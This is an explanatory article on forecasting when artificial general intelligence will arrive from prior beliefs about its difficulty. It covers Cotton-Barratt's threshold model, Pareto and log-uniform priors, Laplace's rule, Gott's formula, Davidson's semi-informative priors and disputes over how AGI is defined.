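# Forecasting general AI from assumptions about how hard it is to build

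## What it means to forecast AGI from its difficulty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of mental work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Building it has been one of the central aims of AI research since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Nobody knows how much effort it will take, so some forecasters assign probabilities to different amounts, take into account the effort researchers have already made without success, and estimate when the rest will be done.

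Trend extrapolation and expert surveys are two alternatives to forecasting AGI from its difficulty. Trend extrapolation measures how AI abilities have grown and extends the curve to some chosen level. Expert surveys collect dates and probabilities from AI researchers or experienced forecasters and combine their answers.

AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The wording follows Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some definitions are less demanding and others more so, and the difference matters a good deal.

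### The threshold model

The simplest version of the idea comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research problems when nobody knows the chance of success. He supposes that a problem has a threshold, D, which he calls its difficulty. Once people have put D resources into the problem they have the complete solution, and before that they have nothing. The resources can be money, years or researcher-years (one researcher working for one year). For AI they can also be compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a system, usually in training it.

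If a forecaster knew D, the effort needed to build AGI, her graph of the probability of success against effort would stay at zero until D and then jump to one. Since she doesn't, she averages the graphs for many possible values of D, which gives a smooth rising curve. The probabilities on that curve are her degrees of belief about a fixed but unknown number, not a measure of randomness in the research.

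Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this is a simplification, since resources are not all alike and a team can get lucky. He thought that allowing for this would not shift expectations by much, but he left the careful check for later. When applied to AGI, the threshold model also leaves out the useful and profitable results that AI has produced for years. Davidson leaves them out deliberately. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI does not exist yet, and he asks what that person should believe about the coming decades. The answer is meant as a starting point, to be combined with whatever else one knows.

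### From difficulty to dates

Every forecast of this kind takes three steps.

1. Choose a probability distribution over D. This is the *prior*, the forecaster's beliefs before she takes the failure so far into account.
2. Remove the part of the distribution at or below the effort already spent, because D cannot lie there, and rescale the rest so that it adds up to one. The result is the *posterior*.
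3. Forecast how fast effort will pile up, and read off when the total will pass each remaining value of D.

Suppose, for example, that D is 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 researcher-years, and a forecaster considers all six values equally likely. If the field has put in 2,000 researcher-years without building AGI, the forecaster can rule out the two lowest values, and the probability of each of the other four rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

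| Difficulty (researcher-years) | Prior | Posterior | Years away if the field adds 1,000 a year | Years away if total effort doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/6 | 0 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 1/6 | 0 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 6 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 14 | 6 |
| 32,000 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 30 | 8 |

The *median* is the point by which the forecaster gives success a 50% chance. In the toy case, it was 4,000 researcher-years before any work began and has risen to 8,000 after failure so far. An *80% interval* runs from the point where the chance of success reaches 10% to the point where it reaches 90%. Here that is 4,000 to 32,000 researcher-years, which includes all four remaining values because four are too few to exclude any.

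The last two columns show the third step, and both use the same beliefs about difficulty. At a steady pace, the median is six years away and the hardest case is thirty. If effort doubles every two years, the median is four years away and the hardest case is eight. People who agree on how hard AGI is can therefore still disagree about when it will arrive, by two years at the median and 22 years in the hardest case.

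In general, write F(x) for the prior probability that D is no greater than x, and z for the effort spent so far. Then the posterior probability that D is no greater than x is

(F(x) − F(z)) / (1 − F(z)).

When x is the total effort the field will have spent by some future date, the formula gives the probability of AGI by that date. In the toy case, x = 8,000 gives (4/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) = 1/2, which matches the table.

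The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far. In the toy case, the first 1,000 researcher-years carry a 1/6 chance, and if they fail, the next 1,000 carry a 1/5 chance. The gaps between the values then widen, so the field must put in another 2,000 for a 1/4 chance, then 4,000 for 1/3, then 8,000 for 1/2. Per thousand researcher-years, those chances average 1/8, then 1/12, then 1/16, so the hazard rate falls after the first 2,000. If the six values were 1,000 apart, it would instead rise steadily from 1/6 to certainty. A long run of failure can therefore make success look nearer or further off depending on the shape of the prior, which is why so much of the argument in this field is about shapes, chiefly the Pareto and the log-uniform.

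The second step uses only the fact that the effort so far has failed, but forecasters often know more than that. Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody thinks an extra $100 today will complete fusion power, because we can see enough of the problem to know that the solution isn't close. Davidson accounts for this kind of knowledge by assuming that failure continues to a later date. His central estimate, given no AGI by the end of 2020, was an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036. For readers who thought the state of the art in 2021 ruled out AGI for another five years, he also calculated the chance given no AGI by 2025, which was 4.6%. That date has now passed, so anyone who thinks no AGI existed by then, and who keeps the rest of Davidson's 2021 inputs, should start from 4.6%.

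Forecasters using other methods report their results in the same terms. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He dislikes reducing such a forecast to one number, and uses Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval extends past 2050.

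### Why the difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems like this with giving a laptop to every child. That would also be hard, but we could estimate the cost from the number of children, the price of a laptop and the cost of delivery. The estimate might be off by half. He says we don't know the difficulty of building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence even to within a factor of ten.

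Research is harder to forecast than repetitive work because a research question needs answering only once. Anyone who has timed the proofreading of a few pages can estimate the time for a 100,000-word book fairly well, since the slow and quick pages average out. Finding the answer to a research question may take enormous effort, but once it is found there is no need to find it again, so there are no earlier attempts to average over. Breaking the question into smaller ones helps less than one might hope, because a single sub-question may hold nearly all of the difficulty, and progress on the others is then a poor guide to how much work is left.

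He also offers a rough test for this sort of ignorance. A forecaster meets it if, for every value X, she would put at most 30% on D lying between X and 10X. The toy case fails badly because four of its six values lie between 1,000 and 10,000. To pass, a distribution has to spread over more than three orders of magnitude, since three can hold at most 90% of the probability.

The length of a spread like that in years depends on the third step. For example, the threshold might be a thousand times the total effort so far. The field would reach it in thirty years if total effort grew tenfold every decade, but would need about 70,000 years if it kept adding effort at the average rate of its first seventy years.

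It is debatable whether people are still that ignorant about AGI, and much of the disagreement over whether to use the difficulty method or extrapolate trends stems from this question. Davidson thinks his approach suits a project that has no close analogues and whose difficulty is deeply uncertain, but is pointless when one can measure how much of the project is complete and how fast it is advancing. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so it would be silly to forecast it from a starting point of ignorance. The trend is the better guide to AGI if some measure of AI ability tracks the remaining distance in the same way, but not if the last stretch contains an obstacle that no current measure detects.

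### What counts as AGI, and whether it is already here

These forecasts assume that we can tell when AGI has been built. An early definition from 1997 work on international security, quoted by the AI evaluation group METR, covered systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI, in which "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems across ten domains such as memory, reasoning and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored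 57%.

These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. Doing "most" valuable work is a lower requirement than doing "virtually any" cognitive task, but valuable work includes physical jobs such as plumbing, which Davidson's definition leaves out. Davidson also limits the cost, so a system that could do everything at ten times a human's wage would not yet count.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, whatever kind of system produces them. Ord means civilisation-scale changes, such as a doubling of the global rate of technological progress. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) relates an older definition by Holden Karnofsky: AI that causes social and economic change comparable to the industrial revolution. Todd notes that a system could do this without being general, if it were superb at scientific research and useless at most other jobs. Transformative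 AI could therefore come before AGI.

In early 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. According to Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual human has either. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," says the lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, referring to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

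Todd thinks it has not, partly because he compares models with human experts, since employers hire people who specialise in a job rather than people picked at random. He found the models of early 2026 weaker than experts at novel research and at leading a company. He judged them worse than almost anyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, learning from long experience, and finding their way around websites. The judgement about websites is out of date, since OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to work directly inside ordinary software. His point about the comparison still holds. The San Diego paper compares a model with one person, whereas Davidson's definition compares it with people who are good at each task, and a system can pass the first test long before the second.

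The Astra release revived the dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) took as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Researchers disagree too. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models,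 and two pioneers of the field, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who think today's systems still fall short.

The second step of a difficulty forecast depends on which definition of AGI the forecaster uses. On Agüera y Arcas's definition, the field passed D some years ago, so there is nothing left to cut or forecast. On Davidson's, nobody has shown a system that does virtually any cognitive task at human cost, so the failures still count and the posterior keeps moving outward. A forecaster can't mix the two. If she chose her prior for a modest definition, saw AI meet it, and then adopted a stricter one, she can count the years so far as failures only if she also revises her prior to assume greater difficulty.

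Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the plain can see it and plan for it, but once they have climbed into the first haze they cannot say at which step they entered it. He thinks it is already "a bit misty". Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), said AI crosses most people's threshold for AGI somewhere between the model before Astra and the one after it. An uncertainty of one or two models is negligible next to a prior that covers several orders of magnitude, but it matters a lot when forecasting the next three years. The forecasting site Metaculus runs separate questions on a "weakly general" AI and on a "general" one, which has to meet a stricter bar. In mid-2026 the median was September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second, a gap of about three years that comes from the definition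 alone.

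## Power-law and log-uniform beliefs about difficulty

After defining AGI, a forecaster needs a prior for its difficulty, D. Suppose she can't say whether D is nearer ten years of work or ten thousand. A bell curve centred on 100 years would be a poor choice, because it assumes a firm belief about the scale of the problem. Cotton-Barratt looks for priors that assume as little as possible about scale, and arrives at the power law and the log-uniform distribution.

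### From ignorance of scale to a Pareto distribution

A prior is *scale-free* if its shape stays the same when the forecaster changes units. Switching from years to months makes every value of D twelve times larger, but she learns nothing about AGI by doing it, so only the height of her curve should change. Only power laws have this property. Their density (the probability per unit of difficulty) is proportional to 1/D^(1+α), where the shape parameter α sets how quickly it falls. With α = 1, doubling any value of D divides the density by four.

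A power law over all positive numbers is not a proper probability distribution, since its total is infinite. If α is above zero, the trouble lies near D = 0, where the density shoots up, and the update on failure removes it. When the field has spent effort z without success, the forecaster cuts away everything up to z and rescales the rest. What remains is a Pareto distribution:

P(D > x, given failure up to z) = (z/x)^α.

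After effort z has been spent without success, the hazard rate is α/z, so doubling the failed effort halves the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds. The median total effort required is z × 2^(1/α), which is twice the effort already spent if α is 1 and four times if α is 0.5.

A stricter requirement is that a change of units leave the probabilities themselves unchanged, not only the shape of the curve. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) follows an argument by E. T. Jaynes to derive a density of exactly 1/D from this requirement, which is the power law with α = 0. This density gives every doubling of difficulty the same weight. It gives no forecast, however, because the total weight above z is infinite, so any finite stretch of further effort gets a zero share of it. Getting a forecast from near-total ignorance requires either an α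 above zero or an upper limit on D.

### The log-uniform alternative

Cotton-Barratt prefers the upper limit. He expects a person's real beliefs about a hard problem to form a broad, smooth hump when plotted on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Drawing the hump exactly would be laborious, so he replaces it with a flat box that runs from x, the effort at which the problem could first plausibly be solved, to y, the most it could plausibly take. In the case he draws, the box is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

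The chance of success by the time the field has spent z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If x = 7 years and y = 700 years, each factor of ten gets half the probability, so a forecaster with these beliefs in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years.

Before any work begins, the chance of success from one more unit at z is 1/(z ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. After failure up to z, it rises to

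1/(z ln(y/z)).

Taking past failure into account doubles the annual probability of AGI at 70 years from 0.31% to 0.62%, because failure has ruled out half of the distribution and all of the probability is now in the other half. The updated probability no longer depends on the lower bound, so people who disagree about how easy AGI might have been in 1956 can still agree about the future.

This hazard rate has the same form as the Pareto one, α/z, but with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. With 70 years spent and an upper bound of 700, 1/ln(y/z) is 0.43. To match α = 1 today, the upper bound would have to be only 190 years. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find it easier to judge an upper bound than a shape parameter, since we naturally have opinions about bounds.

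A Pareto hazard rate keeps falling, but a log-uniform one starts rising once effort passes about 37% of the upper bound y, because D must lie in the shrinking range that remains. With an upper bound of 700 years, the rise starts after 258 years of trying.

### Seventy years without AGI

The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, 70 years before 2026. If we treat every year as the same amount of effort, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives a chance of 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. A log-uniform distribution up to 700 years gives a chance of ln(80/70)/ln(700/70), or 5.8%.

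| Belief about difficulty | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 10% | Years until it reaches 50% | Years until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 12.5% | 8 | 70 | 630 |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 6.5% | 16 | 210 | 6,930 |
| Log-uniform up to 700 years | 5.8% | 18 | 151 | 486 |
| Log-uniform up to 7,000 years | 2.9% | 41 | 630 | 4,347 |

The ten-year chances differ by a factor of about four and the medians by a factor of nine. A forecaster who moves from a Pareto with α = 0.5 to a log-uniform capped at 700 years gives a slightly lower chance of general AI in the next decade, but her median moves 59 years earlier. Because the Pareto has a long tail and the capped log-uniform has none, the near-term chance is a poor guide to the median.

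Summarising such beliefs by their mean would be a mistake. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean of a Pareto distribution is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, because it depends entirely on waits far longer than any we have evidence about. The median is much less sensitive to these long waits.

All the waits in the table assume that effort stays constant. Effort in AI has grown enormously, so measuring it in researcher-years or compute makes the forecast dates much earlier.

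### Predicting when the path becomes clear

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had applied the Pareto model to AGI before Cotton-Barratt, who credits them. In their paper, they try to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress is needed, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein was a research associate, quotes them comparing AI to an aeroplane and asking "when it will start taxiing to the runway" rather than when it will take off.

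Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, give three arguments for using a Pareto distribution. The first is dimensional analysis, the same kind of reasoning about units that leads to the scale-free prior. The second is a connection with stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent random amounts drawn from them are added together. The bell curve is the best known of these, and all the others have power-law tails. The third extends Laplace's rule of succession to an event that occurs at a constant but unknown rate.

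An AI-generated abstract of the paper gives taxiing, if it had not begun by 2013, a 13% chance of starting in the next 30 years and a 20% chance of starting 40 to 90 years after 2013. If the wait is measured from 1956, the 13% corresponds to an α of about one third, which is lower than either Pareto in the table. But the two figures don't fit together. If the hazard rate never rises, as in any Pareto, a 13% chance in the first 30 years implies at most about a 17% chance between years 40 and 90. One of the figures is probably garbled or refers to a different event, so neither deserves much weight.

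They argue that a Pareto distribution should make us emphasize short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. This practical conclusion doesn't depend on the numbers above. In the 70-year example, a Pareto with α = 1 has its median 70 years away and puts 12.5% of its probability on the next decade, while a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years puts less than 1% there.

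The date of taxiing is only a lower bound on the date of AGI, and people could disagree about whether it has passed. Someone who believes that current trends in AI ability measure the remaining distance to AGI thinks the plane is already moving, so she has no need for a model that predicts when taxiing will begin.

### An unknown rate instead of an unknown threshold

The threshold model does not include luck. Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI start from the opposite extreme, a model in which successes occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. If a forecaster knew λ, the chance of no success in the next t years would be e^(−λt), however long she had already waited. Because she doesn't know λ, each year without success is evidence that λ is low.

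The usual tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession: after S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S+1)/(T+2). But time doesn't come divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a chance of 2/3. Her colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because the rule gave them different priors. Before seeing any records, she would have given a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and he would have given it 1/11. (Davidson applies the trial version to AGI, and deals with this by choosing the chance for the first year himself.)

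To get rid of the arbitrary choice, one can cut the T years of failure into N equal trials and let N grow. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of

(N+1) / (N + Nt/T + 1)

that all of them fail. As N becomes very large, this approaches

1/(1 + t/T).

With T = 70 and t = 10, the chance of no success is 7/8, so the chance of success is 12.5%. The formula is the Pareto distribution with α = 1, written in years.

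Sevilla and Erdil also try to derive the rule from a prior on λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time. That prior is proportional to 1/λ, and after S successes in T years it gives a chance of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that none follow in the next t years. This works well for earthquakes, but when S = 0 the chance is 1 for every t, meaning that success will never come. They therefore add one virtual success to the record, which restores 1/(1 + t/T).

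They support that choice with a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives simpler computer programs more weight. They consider only programs that print some number k of zeros and then print ones forever. A standard encoding gives each of these programs a weight of about 1/k². After a long run of zeros, the chance of a further run follows the same formula.

The number of virtual successes, v, can be fractional. Adding v of them makes the chance of no success (1 + t/T)^(−v), so v is the same parameter as α. Choosing α = 0.5 amounts to adding half a virtual success.

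Ord reaches the same result from a different prior, in which λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. As the wait grows, the median remaining time again approaches the time already elapsed. The forecaster's hazard rate keeps falling, although the real chance of success is the same every year, because she keeps lowering her estimate of that chance. For the hazard rate to keep falling, she must give some probability to true rates arbitrarily close to zero. If she were certain that the true rate was at least 1% a year, her forecast would eventually settle at 1%, and further failure would no longer lower it.

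Luck makes no difference to the forecast in this case. The forecast can be 12.5% whether success comes at a fixed threshold, with no luck involved, or at a constant rate, purely by luck.

### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates or thresholds. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit. His visit therefore had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

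Gott gives something that has lasted T years a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) of lasting at least t more. Applied to the 70-year period without AGI, this gives an even chance of another 70 years without it and a 12.5% chance that the period ends within ten. Gott's usual 95% interval for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, which puts AGI between 1.8 and 2,730 years from now.

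*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's argument does not provide independent support for α = 1. Gott's argument is sound for someone who comes across a thing in progress and has no idea when it began, because she can judge herself equally likely to be at any point in its life. Caves argues that this reasoning no longer helps once she learns the thing's age. She can then only take her prior for the total duration and rule out durations shorter than that age.

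Gott has also endorsed a Bayesian version, which starts from the 1/D prior and multiplies it by another 1/D. The extra factor is meant to account for the many other ages at which we could have seen a long-lived thing. Caves replies that the chance of finding a thing in progress is also proportional to D, so the two effects cancel. Ruling out durations shorter than the thing's current age then yields Gott's formula only if the prior was 1/D² from the start, which is the power law with α = 1. Gott's argument therefore assumes the value of α that it appears to establish.

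Caves thinks we should use Gott's formula only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. In 1999 he listed his colleagues' dogs and picked the six that were over ten years old. The formula gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

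Gott's 95% intervals have done better. Ord reports that 44 plays were running on and off Broadway when Gott published in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. About 94% of the reigns of 313 world leaders also ended within theirs. Caves is not impressed by this sort of success, because the upper limits are so large that almost nothing exceeds them. He would look instead at the high chances the formula gives to very long survival. For AGI, it gives a one-in-five chance that the wait lasts at least another 280 years. Anyone who knows how fast effort is growing, or who trusts a trend in AI ability, has a time scale that the formula ignores.

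### Choosing α and the upper bound

Ignorance of scale is enough to justify a power law, but it doesn't determine the value of α. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to deduce it and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved.

In Ord's examples, α depends on the process behind the wait. If an unseen quantity wanders up and down at random and the wait ends when it falls below some level, α is 0.5. If the chance of success is constant but uncertain, α is 1. If that chance grows in proportion to time, and the forecaster is unsure only how steeply, α is 2. With α = 2, the 70-year example gives a 23% chance in the next ten years and a median of 29 years. Growing investment in AI would be a reason to consider the higher values, though counting effort directly would account for that growth more cleanly.

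Mathematical conjectures are an obvious source of data, since the dates when they were posed and proved are often known. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) could not reject the simplest model, a constant chance of proof of about 1% a year. If AGI had a known rate like that, 70 years of failure would not change the forecast, and the chance of success in the next decade would be just under 10%. But they also had too little data to determine the shape of the distribution. The number of mathematicians has grown so much that it hides how long a conjecture would take at a steady level of effort, and the history of AI has the same problem.

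Nuño Sempere set up a more direct test in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023). He collected 206 conjectures and the year each was proposed, and planned to check after a few years whether the rule, given only their ages, had assigned about the right chances of a solution. Even a good result would apply to AGI only if building it resembles proving a conjecture.

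Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is *aggressive*, meaning it tends to predict success too soon, because the virtual success makes low rates unlikely before any evidence comes in. In their example of large earthquakes in Chile, this kind of assumption matters less as the record grows. With three earthquakes on record, Laplace's rule applied month by month gives a 24% chance of none in the next seven and a half years, compared with 38% under the 1/λ prior. With 14 earthquakes and yearly trials, the figures are 40% and 44%. For AGI, there have been no real successes yet, so the forecast depends on the virtual one.

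The early years of AI show the problem most clearly. In 1957, after one year of failure, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Sevilla and Erdil say not to use it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, and this is why. One can also ask how surprising the failures since 1957 would have been to people with each set of beliefs:

| Belief held in 1957, after one year of failure | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2026 |
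|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1.4% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 12% |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 700 years | 35% |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 7,000 years | 52% |

Taken at face value, the record counts heavily against α = 1, but the calculation depends on the starting date. Someone who adopted α = 1 in 1966, after ten years of failure, would have given a 14% chance to no AGI by 2026, so that outcome is not very surprising. A forecaster who thought from the beginning that AGI was decades away had information about scale, and so had no reason to use a scale-free prior.

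The upper bound in a log-uniform model is arbitrary too, but we can check it against Cotton-Barratt's own standard for deep uncertainty, under which no more than 30% of the prior may fall within any factor of ten. A log-uniform prior meets this standard only if the upper bound is at least about 2,150 times the lower one. If the upper bound is 7,000 years, the lower bound must be about three years or less, which is possible. If the upper bound is 700 years, the lower bound must be about four months or less, so someone who chooses 700 is claiming to know quite a lot about how hard AGI can be.

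Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where a log-uniform distribution has the wrong shape. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve the problem for 100,000 units of effort, and the only doubt is whether someone will find a quicker one, the distribution should have a spike near 100,000. If instead every solution includes 1,000 units of routine work, the total effort cannot be below 1,000, and the probability may be concentrated just above it.

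### Problems that are impossible, or not about to be solved

A Pareto distribution implies that enough effort will eventually solve the problem, but some problems have no solution. A forecaster can allow for this by giving impossibility some probability and updating it along with her other beliefs. Suppose that in 1956 she gave AGI a 90% chance of being possible and, if possible, held the log-uniform beliefs from 7 to 700 years. The chance of seventy years of failure was 50% if AGI was possible and 100% if it wasn't. After those seventy years, her probability that AGI is possible falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. Her forecast for the next ten years is then 4.7%, compared with 5.8% if she had been certain that AGI was possible.

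The correction is modest here, and human brains are a reason to keep it so. They show that general intelligence can exist in a physical system, but not that a computer can do the same work for no more than a human's pay, as Davidson's definition requires. Sevilla and Erdil note that Solomonoff induction, if it includes a program that prints zeros forever, gives that program more and more weight as the failures continue. The time-invariant rule leaves out the possibility of endless failure.

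The opposite complaint is that these models always put the highest probability per year on the immediate future, or close to it. A forecaster who is sure that AGI is at least five years away can correct for this by moving the cut later, as Davidson does, in this case from 70 years to 75. The chance of AGI in the next ten years then falls by about half on every row of the first table, from 12.5% to 6.3% for the Pareto with α = 1 and from 5.8% to 2.9% for the log-uniform up to 700 years. Longer-range forecasts hardly change. With α = 1, the median moves from 70 years away to 80.

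Cotton-Barratt is less concerned about this because he wants to know how much good extra work would do, and a short period with no chance of success has little effect on that, but it matters a great deal to someone forecasting a date. The correction also depends on a judgement about the current state of AI, which the model from ignorance leaves out. A forecaster who looks at today's systems could equally conclude that the probability of AGI in the next ten years is *higher* than in any row of the table.

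### Evidence from whole research fields

Beliefs about a single unknown threshold are hard to test because AGI research will cross it only once. A research field contains many problems, and if their difficulties are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the pattern should be visible in the field's output. Cotton-Barratt assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first and that hard problems are, on average, no more valuable than easy ones. With difficulties spread this way, there are about as many problems between 10 and 20 units of difficulty as between 100 and 200, but the second group takes ten times the work. Each doubling of total effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit, which he calls a law of logarithmic returns.

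Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so he also modelled the case where they work on all of them at once. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort should achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In his model it achieved about a quarter as much. The fit was worse near the end, when few problems were left. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, returns fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, and so a wider range of difficulty, they fell by a factor of 1.9.

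If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly, which is easier to check. Cotton-Barratt found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred logarithmic returns in 1978, after observing that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose steadily while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing budgets. More recently, in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues also concluded that growth is linear.

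Some of this evidence is indirect. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug approvals may have held steady for reasons unrelated to easy discoveries running out. He also cites manufacturing, where each doubling of output tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. To explain this by logarithmic returns, he has to assume that effort spent on learning is proportional to production and that separate improvements multiply together.

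Young fields may behave differently. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. It is unclear how well this count measures progress. Square-root returns would mean that more of the problems are at the difficult end. If AGI were a typical problem from such a field, with the same upper bound of 700 years, its chance of arriving in the next ten years would be 3.2% instead of 5.8%.

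It is also doubtful that AGI is a typical problem from any field. Cotton-Barratt's argument excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest, since returns would jump when someone made it. He recommends the single-problem model for those cases, and AGI is one of the clearest examples of such a discovery. The steady output of other fields makes it more reasonable to spread one's beliefs about D evenly over orders of magnitude, but it can't be used to set an upper bound on D, because the hardest problems in a field are those nobody has solved yet.

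## Davidson's semi-informative priors and the historical record behind them

Cotton-Barratt's priors assume almost nothing about how long research takes. In his 2021 report, Davidson looks at how long other ambitious projects took, works out what someone could reasonably have believed about AGI in 1956, and updates that belief on the years of failure since. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*.

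### Laplace's rule and its two faults

Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession and counts each calendar year since the Dartmouth workshop as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021. If 2021 failed, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 would fail was

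65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever the project is. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, does little better, with 82% for the first ten years. A forecaster who starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years without success, because those years are her only reason for doubt. She should have been doubtful from the start, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first few years.

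The rule's other fault is that its answer depends on the length of a trial, which is why Sevilla and Erdil's two seismologists disagreed. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%. This fault is less serious than the rule's optimism because it hardly affects the forecast for 2036. With monthly trials there had been 768 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 20%, because after so many failures the starting assumption has little effect.

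### Four inputs and one formula

Davidson's solution is to make explicit four choices that are hidden in the calculation above, so that a forecaster can change them.

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. The more there are, the less each failure changes her mind.
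- The *start date* is when failures begin to count as evidence.
- The *definition of a trial* is the amount of time or effort that counts as one attempt. Here it is a calendar year.

Laplace's rule amounts to imagining one success and one failure before the real trials begin. Davidson keeps these imaginary trials but changes how many there are. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, there must be vN imaginary trials in all, so that successes make up 1/N of them. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(vN + n), which simplifies to

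1/(N + n/v).

N represents the forecaster's initial opinion, and n/v represents the effect of failure. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster's beliefs about that chance follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between zero and one.

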